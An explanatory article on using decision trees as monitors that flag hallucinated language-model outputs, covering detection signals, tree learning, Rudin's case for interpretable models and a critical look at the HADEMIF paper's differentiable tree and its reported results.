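# Tree-based monitors for language models: readable rules and detection accuracy

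## Why use a decision tree to watch a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. Because this procedure does not check the text against the facts, language models produce hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or unsupported. Readers often cannot tell them from correct outputs by tone or grammar.

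A monitor is a classifier, separate from the language model, that flags outputs likely to be wrong or unwanted. It takes signals, which are measurements of the model or its text, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers can build one from almost any kind of classifier. A neural detector, which is a monitor built from a neural network, can pick up intricate patterns, but nobody can trace its calculations to a reason for its verdict. A decision tree reaches its verdict through a short sequence of threshold tests that a person can follow. Researchers disagree about how much this readability increases missed errors and false alarms.

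### Signal, classifier, label

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a tree-shaped network to detect hallucinations. *HADEMIF*, their paper, illustrates the task with a question about the date in 1969 when Neil Armstrong first set foot on the Moon. The language model answers "20th July", and a monitor has to pass the answer or flag it.

The signal is a measurement, such as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of "20th July". The classifier turns the signal into a verdict. In the simplest case, it flags every answer whose average falls below a cut-off. The label records whether the answer was actually wrong. Developers need labels to train and score the classifier beforehand, but the monitor has none in daily use.

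Hallucination labels are hard to get right. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) labels short answers by two different rules. Under exact match, an answer counts as a hallucination unless it equals a reference answer. Under the other rule, it counts as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the question is when Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, and the reference is "July 20, 1969". Exact match labels "20th July" a hallucination, although the answer is right. ROUGE-L accepts it because the shared word "July" lifts the score above 0.3, but it also accepts "July 16, 1969", the date of the launch, because two of the three words match. The reference itself depends on the choice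 of time zone, because Armstrong stepped down late in the evening of 20 July in Houston, when it was already 21 July by universal time.

A monitor's accuracy measures how well it predicts the labels assigned by one particular rule, so changing the rule can change the score even when the signal and classifier stay the same.

### Signals from the output

The simplest signal is the mean log-probability. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁ … yₙ, Zhang and colleagues define it as

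(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The score is the average, over all tokens in the answer, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token based on everything before it. Tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have natural logarithms of about −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, and the mean is −0.34. The mean is 0 only if every token has probability 1. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring worse just because they are long.

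Entropy takes in the whole distribution at one step, including the tokens that the model did not choose. Zhou and colleagues compute it as

−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

with j running over the vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of only five tokens. If their probabilities are 0.65, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 1.09. If they are 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, it is about 1.47, and the ceiling, with all five at 0.2, is 1.61. High entropy means that the model spread its probability over many continuations.

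The margin is a cruder measure, equal to the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. It is 0.50 in the first of those distributions and 0.10 in the second. Zhou and colleagues also use a wider version, which averages the differences in probability between all pairs of the ten most likely tokens. Entropy and margin describe a single step, so a monitor that evaluates whole answers has to average them over the answer or take the worst value.

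Consistency needs more than one answer. The developer puts the same question to the model B times and measures how well the results agree. The formula in *HADEMIF* is

s = 2/(B(B−1)) · Σ cos(uⁱ, uʲ), summed over all pairs i < j

u stands for a response's vector of logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Zhou and colleagues set B to 3, which gives three pairs. A version that needs only the text would use the share of pairs in which both answers state the same thing. For example, if two answers give 20 July and one gives 21 July, one pair in three agrees, so the consistency is 0.33.

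All four signals describe how the model distributes probability, and a model can put nearly all of it on a falsehood. If the training text repeated a wrong date often enough, the model may give that date every time with high probability, a wide margin and low entropy. No classifier that uses only these signals can distinguish such an error from a correct answer with the same values.

### Signals from inside the model

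Developers with access to the model's internals can use further signals. At each layer, the model computes a hidden state for every token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Zhou and colleagues argue that hidden states contain evidence of hallucination that is absent from the output probabilities, and they use a separate detector for each. Attention weights, another internal signal, record how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one. A monitor can use them to measure, for instance, what share of the weight falls on a document in the prompt and what share falls on the model's own previous words.

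A single number in a hidden state, such as number 412 at layer 15, does not stand for anything that a person could state. Researchers try to fix this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can describe many of these features in words. This matters for a decision tree because a test such as "number 412 is above 0.3" is visible but explains nothing, whereas the same test on a feature with a good description may explain a great deal.

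### How a tree is grown

A decision tree learns its tests from labelled examples. In the usual greedy method, the software looks for the test that best separates wrong answers from correct ones, splits the examples by it, and repeats the search within each group.

"Best" needs a measure, and a common one is information gain. If a share p of the answers in a group is wrong, the entropy of the labels is

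H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

The entropy of the labels in a group of answers is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 when all the labels agree. The entropy signal above uses the same formula, but applies it to the token probabilities at one step of one answer. The information gain of a test is the label entropy before the split minus the average label entropy after it, with each group weighted by its size.

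In an invented set of 200 answers, 100 are wrong, so the entropy is 1 bit. The software tries every signal at every threshold, including a consistency threshold of 0.5. This split sends 90 answers left, 72 of them wrong, and 110 right, 28 of them wrong. The left group is 80% wrong, with an entropy of about 0.722 bits, and the right group is about 25% wrong, with 0.818 bits. The weighted average is 0.45 × 0.722 + 0.55 × 0.818, or about 0.775, so the gain is about 0.225 bits. A split on the margin might produce two groups of 100 with 60 and 40 wrong answers, for a gain of only 0.029 bits. The consistency split has the largest gain, so it becomes the root of the tree. Some software uses Gini impurity, 2p(1−p), instead of entropy. The consistency split reduces it from 0.5 to about 0.353, and the two measures usually lead to similar tests.

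The search then repeats within each group and may choose a different signal. For example, it might choose mean log-probability on the left and the margin on the right. The tree then has depth 2 and four leaves, which are end points that each hold a verdict or an estimated probability of error.

| Consistency | Next test | Answers | Wrong | Estimated probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | mean log-probability below −1.0 | 60 | 54 | 90% |
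| below 0.5 | mean log-probability −1.0 or above | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.5 or above | margin below 0.2 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.5 or above | margin 0.2 or above | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

One path through the tree flags an answer when the repeated answers mostly agree but the two most likely tokens are less than 0.2 apart, because 18 of the 30 training answers like that were wrong. This rule is the tree's complete computation for such an answer.

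If every leaf where an error is more likely than not is flagged, this tree classifies 80% of its training answers correctly, compared with 77% for the single split on consistency. The test on mean log-probability adds nothing to that improvement, because both of its leaves are flagged, but it does rank the flagged answers. A reviewer with time for 60 answers would want those in the leaf with a 90% error rate, and the accuracy figure does not reflect this benefit.

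Studies of monitors often report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random wrong output above a random correct one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the invented data, the single split has an AUROC of 0.77 and the four-leaf tree reaches about 0.85. The tree can give only three different scores, so nearly a fifth of the pairs are ties, a limitation that a classifier with a continuous score does not have.

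These figures come from the training answers and would probably be lower on new answers. Without a limit, a greedy learning algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one class, and by then it is fitting chance patterns in the sample. Developers therefore cap the depth, require a minimum number of examples per leaf, or prune branches afterwards.

### What a person can read in other classifiers

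Among classifiers given the same four named signals, a single shallow tree is the easiest to read. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven thresholds. Readability depends more on depth than on whether the classifier is a tree. Zhang and colleagues trained what they call shallow trees for their "interpretable decision boundaries", at depths from 3 to 20, and a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. A patient reader could follow one path through a tree that large, but nobody could read all of it.

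A weighted sum of four signals has four weights, which show the direction and strength of each signal's effect, but the reason for any one flag is a total of contributions and not a rule. The linear probe also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but its inputs are the numbers in a hidden state. Those numbers have no names, so a list of several thousand weights on them is hardly easier to interpret than a neural network.

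A random forest trains many trees, each on a random resample of the examples and with a random choice of signals at every split, and averages their outputs. Forests usually predict better than a single tree because averaging cancels much of the random error in individual trees. A reader can follow any one tree, but the forest's output depends on all of them.

Gradient boosting, of which XGBoost is a widely used implementation, builds trees in sequence, each predicting the error left by the earlier ones. In its simplest form, it would start the invented example with an estimate of 0.5 for every answer. The remaining error averages +0.30 in the low-consistency group and about −0.25 in the other. The first tree predicts those two values, and the software adds a tenth of each to the estimates, giving 0.53 and about 0.475. A second tree is then fitted to the remaining error, and hundreds of rounds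 may follow. Boosted trees are harder to read than the trees of a forest because each later tree is a correction to a running total and has no meaning alone. For both kinds of ensemble, software can list which signals mattered most overall, which is useful but doesn't explain a particular flag.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, comes last. Zhang and colleagues trained one with layers of 32, 64 and 32 units. With four inputs and two outputs, it has about 4,400 adjustable numbers, and no subset of them corresponds to a rule.

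This ranking holds only when the methods use the same inputs. A decision tree over unnamed hidden-state values can be harder to read than a weighted sum of four familiar signals.

### The reasons for choosing a tree

A decision tree makes most sense when the inputs are few and each means something. A reviewer can check and dispute an input such as "the model gave three different answers." Zhou and colleagues want a tree for much the same reason, as they hope to learn which characteristics of a prediction best reveal a hallucination.

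A small decision tree can also be trained on fewer labelled answers, because a tree with four leaves has few quantities to estimate. This helps because someone has to judge whether each training answer was wrong. But estimates from a small set are imprecise. If a leaf has 30 answers and an error rate of 60%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 45% or 75%. The thresholds are uncertain too, and a different sample of 200 answers might put a different signal at the root, though the printed tree would look just as definite.

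Because a decision tree's thresholds are visible, a developer can catch a silly rule before it does harm, or deliberately change a cut-off when the language model changes. The ability to flag more or fewer outputs is a separate matter and is not specific to trees, since an operator can do that with any classifier that gives a score, including a neural network.

The longest-standing argument for tree-based monitors is that they need little computing time. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models* (Zhu, Conde and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scheme that used a random forest to check two text models, T5, which summarised news, and OPUS-MT, which translated Chinese into English. The forest had 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10. It used only 16 properties of the output text, including the frequency of vowels, of verbs, and of words with the same character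 three or more times in a row. Extracting these features and running the forest took 11 milliseconds per text on an ordinary processor, compared with 453 milliseconds for T5 and 113 for OPUS-MT on a graphics card.

To produce the errors, Zhu and colleagues simulated hardware faults. They flipped single bits in the models' parameters, as radiation can do to a chip, and kept 100 flips per model that changed at least one output. Many of the resulting texts were gibberish. The forest missed 11% of the corrupted summaries and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean ones. For translation, it missed 9% and raised false alarms on 1%. The paper reports recall of 93% and 95%, which fits these rates only as an average over corrupted and clean texts. Recall of the corrupted texts alone was 89% and 91%. Zhu and colleagues describe splitting the training and test data by text, so outputs of the same fault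 may well appear in both sets, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

CLED is part of the history of tree-based monitors, but it provides no evidence about hallucinations. "July 16, 1969" and "July 20, 1969" have the same vowels, digit count and grammar, so those features can't distinguish a correct date from a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues themselves point out that grammatical patterns cannot separate "I play basketball" from "I play melon".

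Speed is also not a reason to choose a tree over a small neural network, since an MLP with 4,400 weights runs in next to no time too. In many monitors, most of the computation goes into producing the signal. For example, a consistency score over three answers requires running the language model three times, whichever classifier is used.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

The general argument for readable classifiers comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited by its journal date, 2019), she objects to the common practice of training a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow, and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain its outputs. Rudin argues that developers should use an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes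 decisions.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black-box model everywhere would be an equally good model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are incorrect, and the user does not know which ones. Even when the outputs match, the explanation may use different inputs from the model. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race, so an explanation that cites race could closely match the model's predictions even though the model does not use race.

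The path through a decision tree shows exactly why the tree flagged an output, because the path is the computation, whereas explanations of a neural detector's flags are approximate. The tree's path explains only the monitor's decision. If the tree flags a wrong date using a threshold on consistency, that threshold doesn't explain why the language model got the date wrong.

Readability would not justify a large loss of accuracy, but Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in the US justice system that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the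 algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models revealed faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions considerably.

She also offers an explanation for why simple models should so often do well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that predict about as accurately as the best one. When the data are limited or noisy, many different models fit them almost equally well, so the set is large. A large and varied set probably contains a simple model, though this isn't guaranteed for any given dataset.

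Finding the simple model is harder than knowing that it probably exists. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of the greedy tree-growing method CART (1984), gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers that the B belongs to CART and not to trees as such. Greedy methods never revise an early split and may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. The alternative is to search for the tree f that minimises

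(share of training examples that f misclassifies) + λ × (number of leaves)

With a penalty λ of 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. In the invented example, the tree with two leaves scores 0.23 + 0.02 = 0.25 and the one with four leaves scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. Removing the test on mean log-probability, which changed no verdict, leaves three leaves and the lowest score, 0.23. However, the smaller tree no longer distinguishes 90% risk from 60% risk, so the AUROC drops from about 0.85 to 0.83. The best tree therefore depends on which measure the developer chooses to optimize. Rudin reports that software now finds accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. A comparison in which a default greedy tree performs worse than a neural network may therefore understate what trees can do.

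In the 2025 paper, Rudin also narrows the claim by separating noisy problems, in which the same inputs can go with different outcomes, from problems with essentially fixed answers. She puts computer vision and natural language processing in the second group and grants that complex neural networks dominate there. She does not discuss monitors for language models, which seem to fall into both groups depending on their inputs. Two answers can have the same consistency and the same mean log-probability while one is right and the other wrong, so a monitor with a handful of output signals faces a noisy problem, the kind on which she expects simple models to perform about as well as complex ones. A monitor that gets the full hidden state has a much richer input but no ready-made meaningful features, so her argument gives much less reason to expect a tree to do well.

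The main reply to Rudin accepts that explanations are inaccurate but denies that this discredits them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists understand the world better by using idealisations, which are deliberate distortions such as a frictionless plane. A simple approximation of a neural detector might help a reviewer in the same way, provided that its distortions do not affect the point at issue. The comparison depends mainly on this condition. A physicist knows that real planes have friction and roughly when it matters, but a reviewer with an automatic explanation of one flag seldom knows where it differs from the detector.

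Selbæk and Hammer (2026) also offer an empirical reply in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, which compares black boxes with an interpretable model on real tabular data. Averaged over datasets and four families of model, the black boxes reached an AUROC of 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer then built a predictor only from the black boxes' SHAP explanations, which divide a prediction among its input features. It reached 0.895. These results suggest that a developer can keep the black box's accuracy and still convey nearly as much as the interpretable model would. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's claim but don't settle the debate.

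The gap of 0.017 is real but small, and it was measured with an additive interpretable model rather than a tree. An additive model sums one curve per feature, so it cannot express that a narrow margin matters only when the repeated answers agree. A tree can express this with two tests. As Rudin objected, an explanation that reproduces most of a model's predictions can still be wrong about the particular flag a reviewer is checking.

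## How does a tree trained by gradient descent detect hallucinations?

The greedy method chooses one test at a time and never revises it. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, starts from arbitrary values for the parameters and adjusts them all together in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error. Zhou and colleagues train a tree this way in HADEMIF, their system for detecting hallucinations and correcting a language model's probabilities. Their tree, the Deep Dynamic Decision Tree (D3T), uses signals from the language model's output, and an MLP uses its hidden states.

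D3T alone ranks wrong answers slightly better than the best single signal in the paper. The larger improvements come from combining the tree with the MLP. The tree has thousands of possible leaves, so a person can read individual rules but not the whole tree.

### Soft bins instead of thresholds

D3T is a modified Deep Neural Decision Tree (DNDT), which Yang, Morillo and Hospedales (2018) introduced in *Deep Neural Decision Trees* to address a problem with hard thresholds. Gradient descent adjusts a threshold according to how the error changes, but a small move usually leaves the error the same. For example, if an answer has a consistency of 0.35 and the threshold moves from 0.33 to 0.34, the answer stays on the same side and the error does not change.

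DNDT therefore uses soft binning, which gives every value a share in every interval. A signal x with n cut points β₁ < … < βₙ has n + 1 bins, and the shares are

softmax((wx + b)/τ), with w = (1, 2, …, n+1) and b = (0, −β₁, −β₁−β₂, …)

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the shares are positive and sum to 1. The temperature τ controls how large a share the highest score gets.

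Yang and colleagues illustrate this with cut points at 0.33 and 0.66, which give the three scores x, 2x − 0.33 and 3x − 0.99. The second score exceeds the first exactly when x is above 0.33, and the third exceeds the second exactly when x is above 0.66, so the highest score always belongs to the bin that contains x. For a consistency signal of 0.5, the scores are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.51. Dividing them by a temperature of 0.1 gives 5.0, 6.7 and 5.1, and softmax turns these into shares of 0.13, 0.72 and 0.15.

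| Consistency | Temperature | Share below 0.33 | Share from 0.33 to 0.66 | Share above 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

For the answer with a consistency of 0.35, moving the lower cut point from 0.33 to 0.34 now reduces the middle bin's share from 0.54 to 0.51. Gradient descent can use that change to find a better cut point.

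### From bins to a verdict

The next step combines the signals with a Kronecker product, which multiplies every share of one signal by every share of the next. Suppose consistency has the shares 0.13, 0.72 and 0.15, and the margin has one cut point and the shares 0.2 (low) and 0.8 (high). The product has six entries, one for each combination of bins, and each combination is a leaf. The leaf for middle consistency and a high margin gets 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.58, and the other five leaves split the remaining 0.42. With hard bins, one leaf would get 1 and the others 0.

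A classifier then stores two numbers for each leaf, one for "hallucinated" and one for "not hallucinated". It takes a weighted sum of each across the leaves, using the leaf weights, to get the tree's estimated probability of hallucination. The cut points and leaf numbers are all adjustable, so gradient descent can train them together.

Unlike a greedy tree, DNDT applies the same cut points everywhere and tests every signal on every path, so its leaves form a grid. Adding a signal with four bins multiplies the number of leaves by four, even if the signal matters only for a few answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DNDT does not scale with the number of signals. For datasets with more than 12 signals, they train ten trees, each on a random subset of ten signals, and take a vote, which loses the readability that motivated the design.

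Trees trained by gradient descent were not more accurate overall than ordinary greedy trees. In a comparison on 14 tabular datasets, a greedy tree had the best test accuracy on eight, while DNDT and a neural network with two hidden layers each had the best on five, counting ties. On one dataset with 54 features, the greedy tree classified 93.9% of examples correctly and the DNDT ensemble classified 49.0% correctly. These results are only indicative, because further tuning might have improved any of the methods.

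Gradient descent lets HADEMIF train a tree as part of a larger network. A greedy algorithm needs a label for every example before it can choose a split, but HADEMIF depends on a differentiable tree's ability to learn from an error measured later in the network.

### A learned number of cut points

DNDT gives every signal the same number of cut points, fixed in advance. D3T learns the number. For signal j it is

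cⱼ = ⌈C · σ(vⱼ)⌉

where C is the maximum allowed, vⱼ is an adjustable number, σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the brackets mean rounding up. With C = 4, a vⱼ of 0 gives 4 × 0.5, or two cut points, and a vⱼ of 1 gives 4 × 0.73, which rounds up to three. Rounding creates the same flat steps as a hard threshold, so the software ignores it when it computes gradients, a trick known as the straight-through estimator.

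Since the sigmoid never reaches 0, every signal keeps at least one cut point. D3T can still ignore a signal if its cut points move outside the range of the data, as Yang and colleagues observed in DNDT.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of learning the number of cut points by putting each tree into the full system. D3T could use up to four cut points, while DNDT always used four. Replacing DNDT with D3T lowered the calibration error (explained below) from 0.045 to 0.034 on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, but only from 0.084 to 0.083 on SciQ, a set of science questions. D3T also did better on the three other measures reported for each dataset. Learning the number of cut points may help, but two datasets are limited evidence.

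### Training without hallucination labels

D3T takes eight signals at each step of the answer: the maximum, minimum and average of the token probabilities, the entropy, the margin between the top two tokens, the wider margin over the top ten, the consistency of three responses, and the length of the logit vector. The average probability is useless as described, because the probabilities sum to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the vocabulary size.

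The MLP has two hidden layers of 512 units and gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. HADEMIF combines the two outputs to adjust the language model's logits. If H is the tree's output and Sᵥ the MLP's score for token v, the adjusted probability is

p̂(v) ∝ exp(uᵥ − H · log Sᵥ)

where uᵥ is the original logit. This is the same as dividing the model's original probability for v by Sᵥ to the power H and rescaling so that everything sums to 1. A high MLP score therefore counts against a token, and the tree's output sets the strength of the correction.

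Suppose the language model is predicting the day in July when Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. It gives "16" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.4, and the MLP scores them 0.8 and 0.2. If H is 0, the probabilities stay the same. If H is 0.5, the probability of "20" rises to 0.57, and if H is 1, it rises to 0.73.

Training minimises the language model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the adjusted probability of each correct token. The method needs questions with reference answers, but nobody has to mark answers as hallucinated. Zhou and colleagues use 2,000 questions for NQ. They train the tree and the MLP for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data) while the language model stays fixed. A second version trains the tree and the MLP for 40 epochs, then alternates between updating them and fine-tuning the language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added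 weights.

### Does the output mean a probability of hallucination?

Zhou and colleagues describe H as the probability that D3T classifies a prediction as a hallucination. The training objective does not give it that meaning. For a correct token y, the rate at which the loss changes as H increases is

log Sᵧ − Σᵥ p̂(v) log Sᵥ

Training raises H when this quantity is negative, which happens when the MLP scores the correct token lower than the average candidate. In the Moon example, the correct token, "20", has the lower score, so training raises H. If the correct token had the higher score, training would have lowered H. The tree therefore learns to predict where the MLP's correction helps.

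That is often where the language model is wrong, but the two don't always coincide. If the model is wrong and the MLP gives all the candidates the same score, the correction has no effect, so training doesn't raise H and the tree may miss the error. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and the MLP's correction would raise it to 0.9, training increases H even though the model's answer was right.

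The scale of H is also partly arbitrary. An H of 0.8 with an MLP score of 0.5 has the same effect as an H of 0.4 with a score of 0.25, because both multiply the token's probability by about 1.74. An output of 0.8 therefore need not mean that 80% of such answers are wrong, and 0.5 is not a natural cut-off.

H can still rank answers well. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a fair test of the tree. A developer who wanted a real probability of error could collect some labelled answers and measure the error rate at each level of H.

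### How well the tree detects errors alone

Zhou and colleagues report one test in which the score comes from D3T alone. They use LLaMA-7B on NQ and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with answers of a word or two, and compare D3T with three single signals that need no training. Perplexity is defined here as the negative of the mean log-probability. Length-normalised entropy averages that quantity over several answers. Lexical similarity, a form of consistency, measures the word overlap between repeated answers.

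All the published baseline figures are identical to those in *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), so they probably come from there. *INSIDE* also tests its own signal, EigenScore, which Zhou and colleagues leave out of their table. To compute EigenScore, Chen and colleagues generate ten answers with the model, take a hidden state from each and measure how widely the ten vectors are spread. The figures below are AUROCs that use ROUGE-L to measure correctness, and Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its score is above 0.5.

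| Score | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.747 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.737 | 0.832 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| EigenScore | 0.771 | 0.829 |
| D3T | 0.776 | 0.842 |

D3T beats the best single signal in its own table by 0.017 on NQ and 0.002 on TriviaQA. Including EigenScore reduces the lead on NQ to 0.005. With sentence similarity instead of ROUGE-L as the measure of correctness, D3T scores 0.772 on NQ, compared with 0.765 for EigenScore, and 0.843 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.836 for perplexity.

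These leads are close to the sampling error. Chen and colleagues used 3,610 questions from NQ. If the model answered about a quarter of them correctly, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.776 would be about 0.008. Zhou and colleagues do not specify which questions they used for the tree. If they used the 1,000 NQ test questions from HADEMIF's main experiments, the standard error would rise to about 0.015. D3T was also trained on question-and-answer pairs, while the single signals were not, so some of its lead may come from the training rather than the tree.

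The labels are another source of doubt. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L labels with the judgements of three human annotators on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and a language model acting as judge disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge model's agreement with the humans was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The choice of label also changed which detector looked best. For Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.816 with ROUGE-L labels, compared with 0.709 for perplexity. With the judge model's labels, EigenScore's AUROC fell to 0.686, below perplexity's 0.700. The study used a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 and different language models, so its results can't be used to correct D3T's scores. But if a change of label can move an AUROC by 0.13, a lead of 0.017 under ROUGE-L is weak evidence of which method finds more factual errors.

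### What the full system achieves

HADEMIF's main result concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. To compute the expected calibration error, the software groups answers by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. A group with an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.5 has a gap of 0.2. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size. GPT-4 judges whether each answer is correct by comparing its meaning with the reference answer, so the labels differ from those in the AUROC test.

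For Llama2-7B on five sets of short-answer questions, the average error falls from 0.118 to 0.070 with the tree and the MLP, and to 0.058 when fine-tuning is added. None of this reduction can be attributed to D3T alone, because the tree only sets the strength of a correction that the MLP supplies. The error is also measured on the language model's adjusted confidence, not on the tree's output.

LitCab, a simpler baseline with no tree, achieves part of the gain by using a single linear layer over the model's internal representation to adjust the logits. It lowers the error to 0.089, or to 0.084 if the logits are also rescaled. On tasks that require whole paragraphs, LitCab and HADEMIF without fine-tuning both average 0.102, compared with 0.107 for the original model.

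HADEMIF's advantage is also smaller in selecting reliable answers than in calibration. Among the half of the answers with the highest confidence, 52.0% are correct with HADEMIF before fine-tuning and 54.1% after. A baseline that measures how often an answer recurs reaches 51.3%, although its calibration error is much higher, at 0.125.

### The most informative signal

That baseline fits Zhou and colleagues' ranking of the signals by information gain, which puts consistency first, ahead of entropy. Their examples show why a second signal can still be useful. Asked for the setting of the book *Hoot*, GPT-2 XL gave the wrong answer "Pennsylvania, Singapore" with a consistency of 0.87, almost as high as the 0.89 for the correct answer, "Florida". The entropies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were 0.64 for the wrong answer and 0.08 for the correct one.

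Information gain needs labels, and the paper does not explain whether the ranking used the tree's predictions or independent judgements of correctness. If it used the tree's predictions, the ranking shows what influences D3T, not what indicates a hallucination. The ranking may also depend on the learning method. On a dataset about the survival of surgical patients, a greedy tree ranked one feature as the most important, but DNDT did not use it in any of Yang and colleagues' ten training runs and was still more accurate (70.9% to 66.1%).

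Extracting all eight signals takes as long as a LoRA update of the language model, and Zhou and colleagues attribute nearly all of that time to consistency. They do not report how D3T performs without this signal.

### Counting the leaves

Zhou and colleagues support the claim that D3T is interpretable with a list of fifty decision rules learned on NQ. The rules cover six signals and show where the cut points lie. Consistency has four, at 0.23, 0.44, 0.67 and 0.85, and therefore five bins. The entropy, the two margins, the maximum probability and the length of the logit vector have three cut points and four bins each. The number of possible leaves is

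5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 5,120

The fifty rules are about 1% of them. The paper's stated upper bound for the whole tree is (C + 1)^Q, where C is the number of cut points and Q is the number of signals. With four cut points and eight signals, the bound is 5⁸, or 390,625.

Many of these leaves are probably empty. The margin between the top two tokens cannot exceed the probability of the top token, so hardly any answer can combine the highest margin with the lowest maximum probability. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of non-empty leaves grows much more slowly than the total. The HADEMIF paper does not report how many of D3T's leaves are occupied or how many answers fall into each. The NQ training data contain 2,000 answers averaging 2.2 tokens, or about 4,400 steps, so even if every step landed in a different leaf, more than 700 of the 5,120 leaves would be empty.

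The diagram of the tree does not make all its rules readable, because it shows only part of the first three layers, which test consistency, entropy and the top-two margin. Each combination of bins for these three signals covers 64 leaves, defined by the other three signals, and the diagram gives only the majority verdict among them. Zhou and colleagues order the layers by the signals' information gain after training, so the order is not learned. How large a tree people can read is an empirical question, but nobody could check 5,120 rules one by one.

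Individual rules are readable but long. One flags an answer if consistency is below 0.23, entropy is at least 0.80, the top-two margin is between 0.31 and 0.53, the top-ten margin is below 0.38, the maximum probability is between 0.29 and 0.61, and the length of the logit vector is below 0.25, with all values rescaled. Most of these conditions aren't needed to reproduce the 50 printed verdicts. Flagging every answer with a maximum probability below 0.61 reproduces 49 of them. Also flagging answers whose logit length is below 0.25 reproduces all 50, using a tree with two tests and three leaves. The best single threshold on consistency reproduces only 37.

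This suggests that a much smaller tree might do nearly as well, as Rudin's argument would predict. Penalizing the number of leaves would be one way to try to find such a tree. However, the fifty rules are a selection and may be unusually clear cases, so they do not prove that the whole tree reduces to two tests.

Soft binning also means that a printed rule is not the complete computation, unlike a path through an ordinary tree. Zhou and colleagues keep the temperature at 0.1, and the bins are narrow, so an answer's weight can spread over many leaves. Suppose an answer's six values lie in the middle of the bins named by one printed rule, with a consistency of 0.555, for example. If D3T takes the signals on the scale printed in the paper, that rule's leaf gets only about 10% of the total weight, and the rest goes to other leaves, mostly neighbouring ones. Neighbouring leaves often agree, so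 the printed verdict may well match the tree's output.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) lists this among DNDT's limitations and notes that hard, deterministic splits require additional modifications. Yang and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature gradually during training. At a temperature of 0.01, the leaf in the example would get almost all the weight. But Zhou and colleagues report stable performance only for temperatures between 0.05 and 0.15 and give no results for a tree with hard splits. The accuracy figures therefore apply to the soft network, and the accuracy of the printed rules is unknown.

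### The missing comparison

The paper varies the MLP's size, the layer that supplies the MLP's hidden states, the maximum number of cut points, the temperature and the starting values. It does not test removing either network, or compare the tree with a neural network given the same inputs. D3T receives eight output signals, while the MLP receives thousands of hidden-state values and performs a different task.

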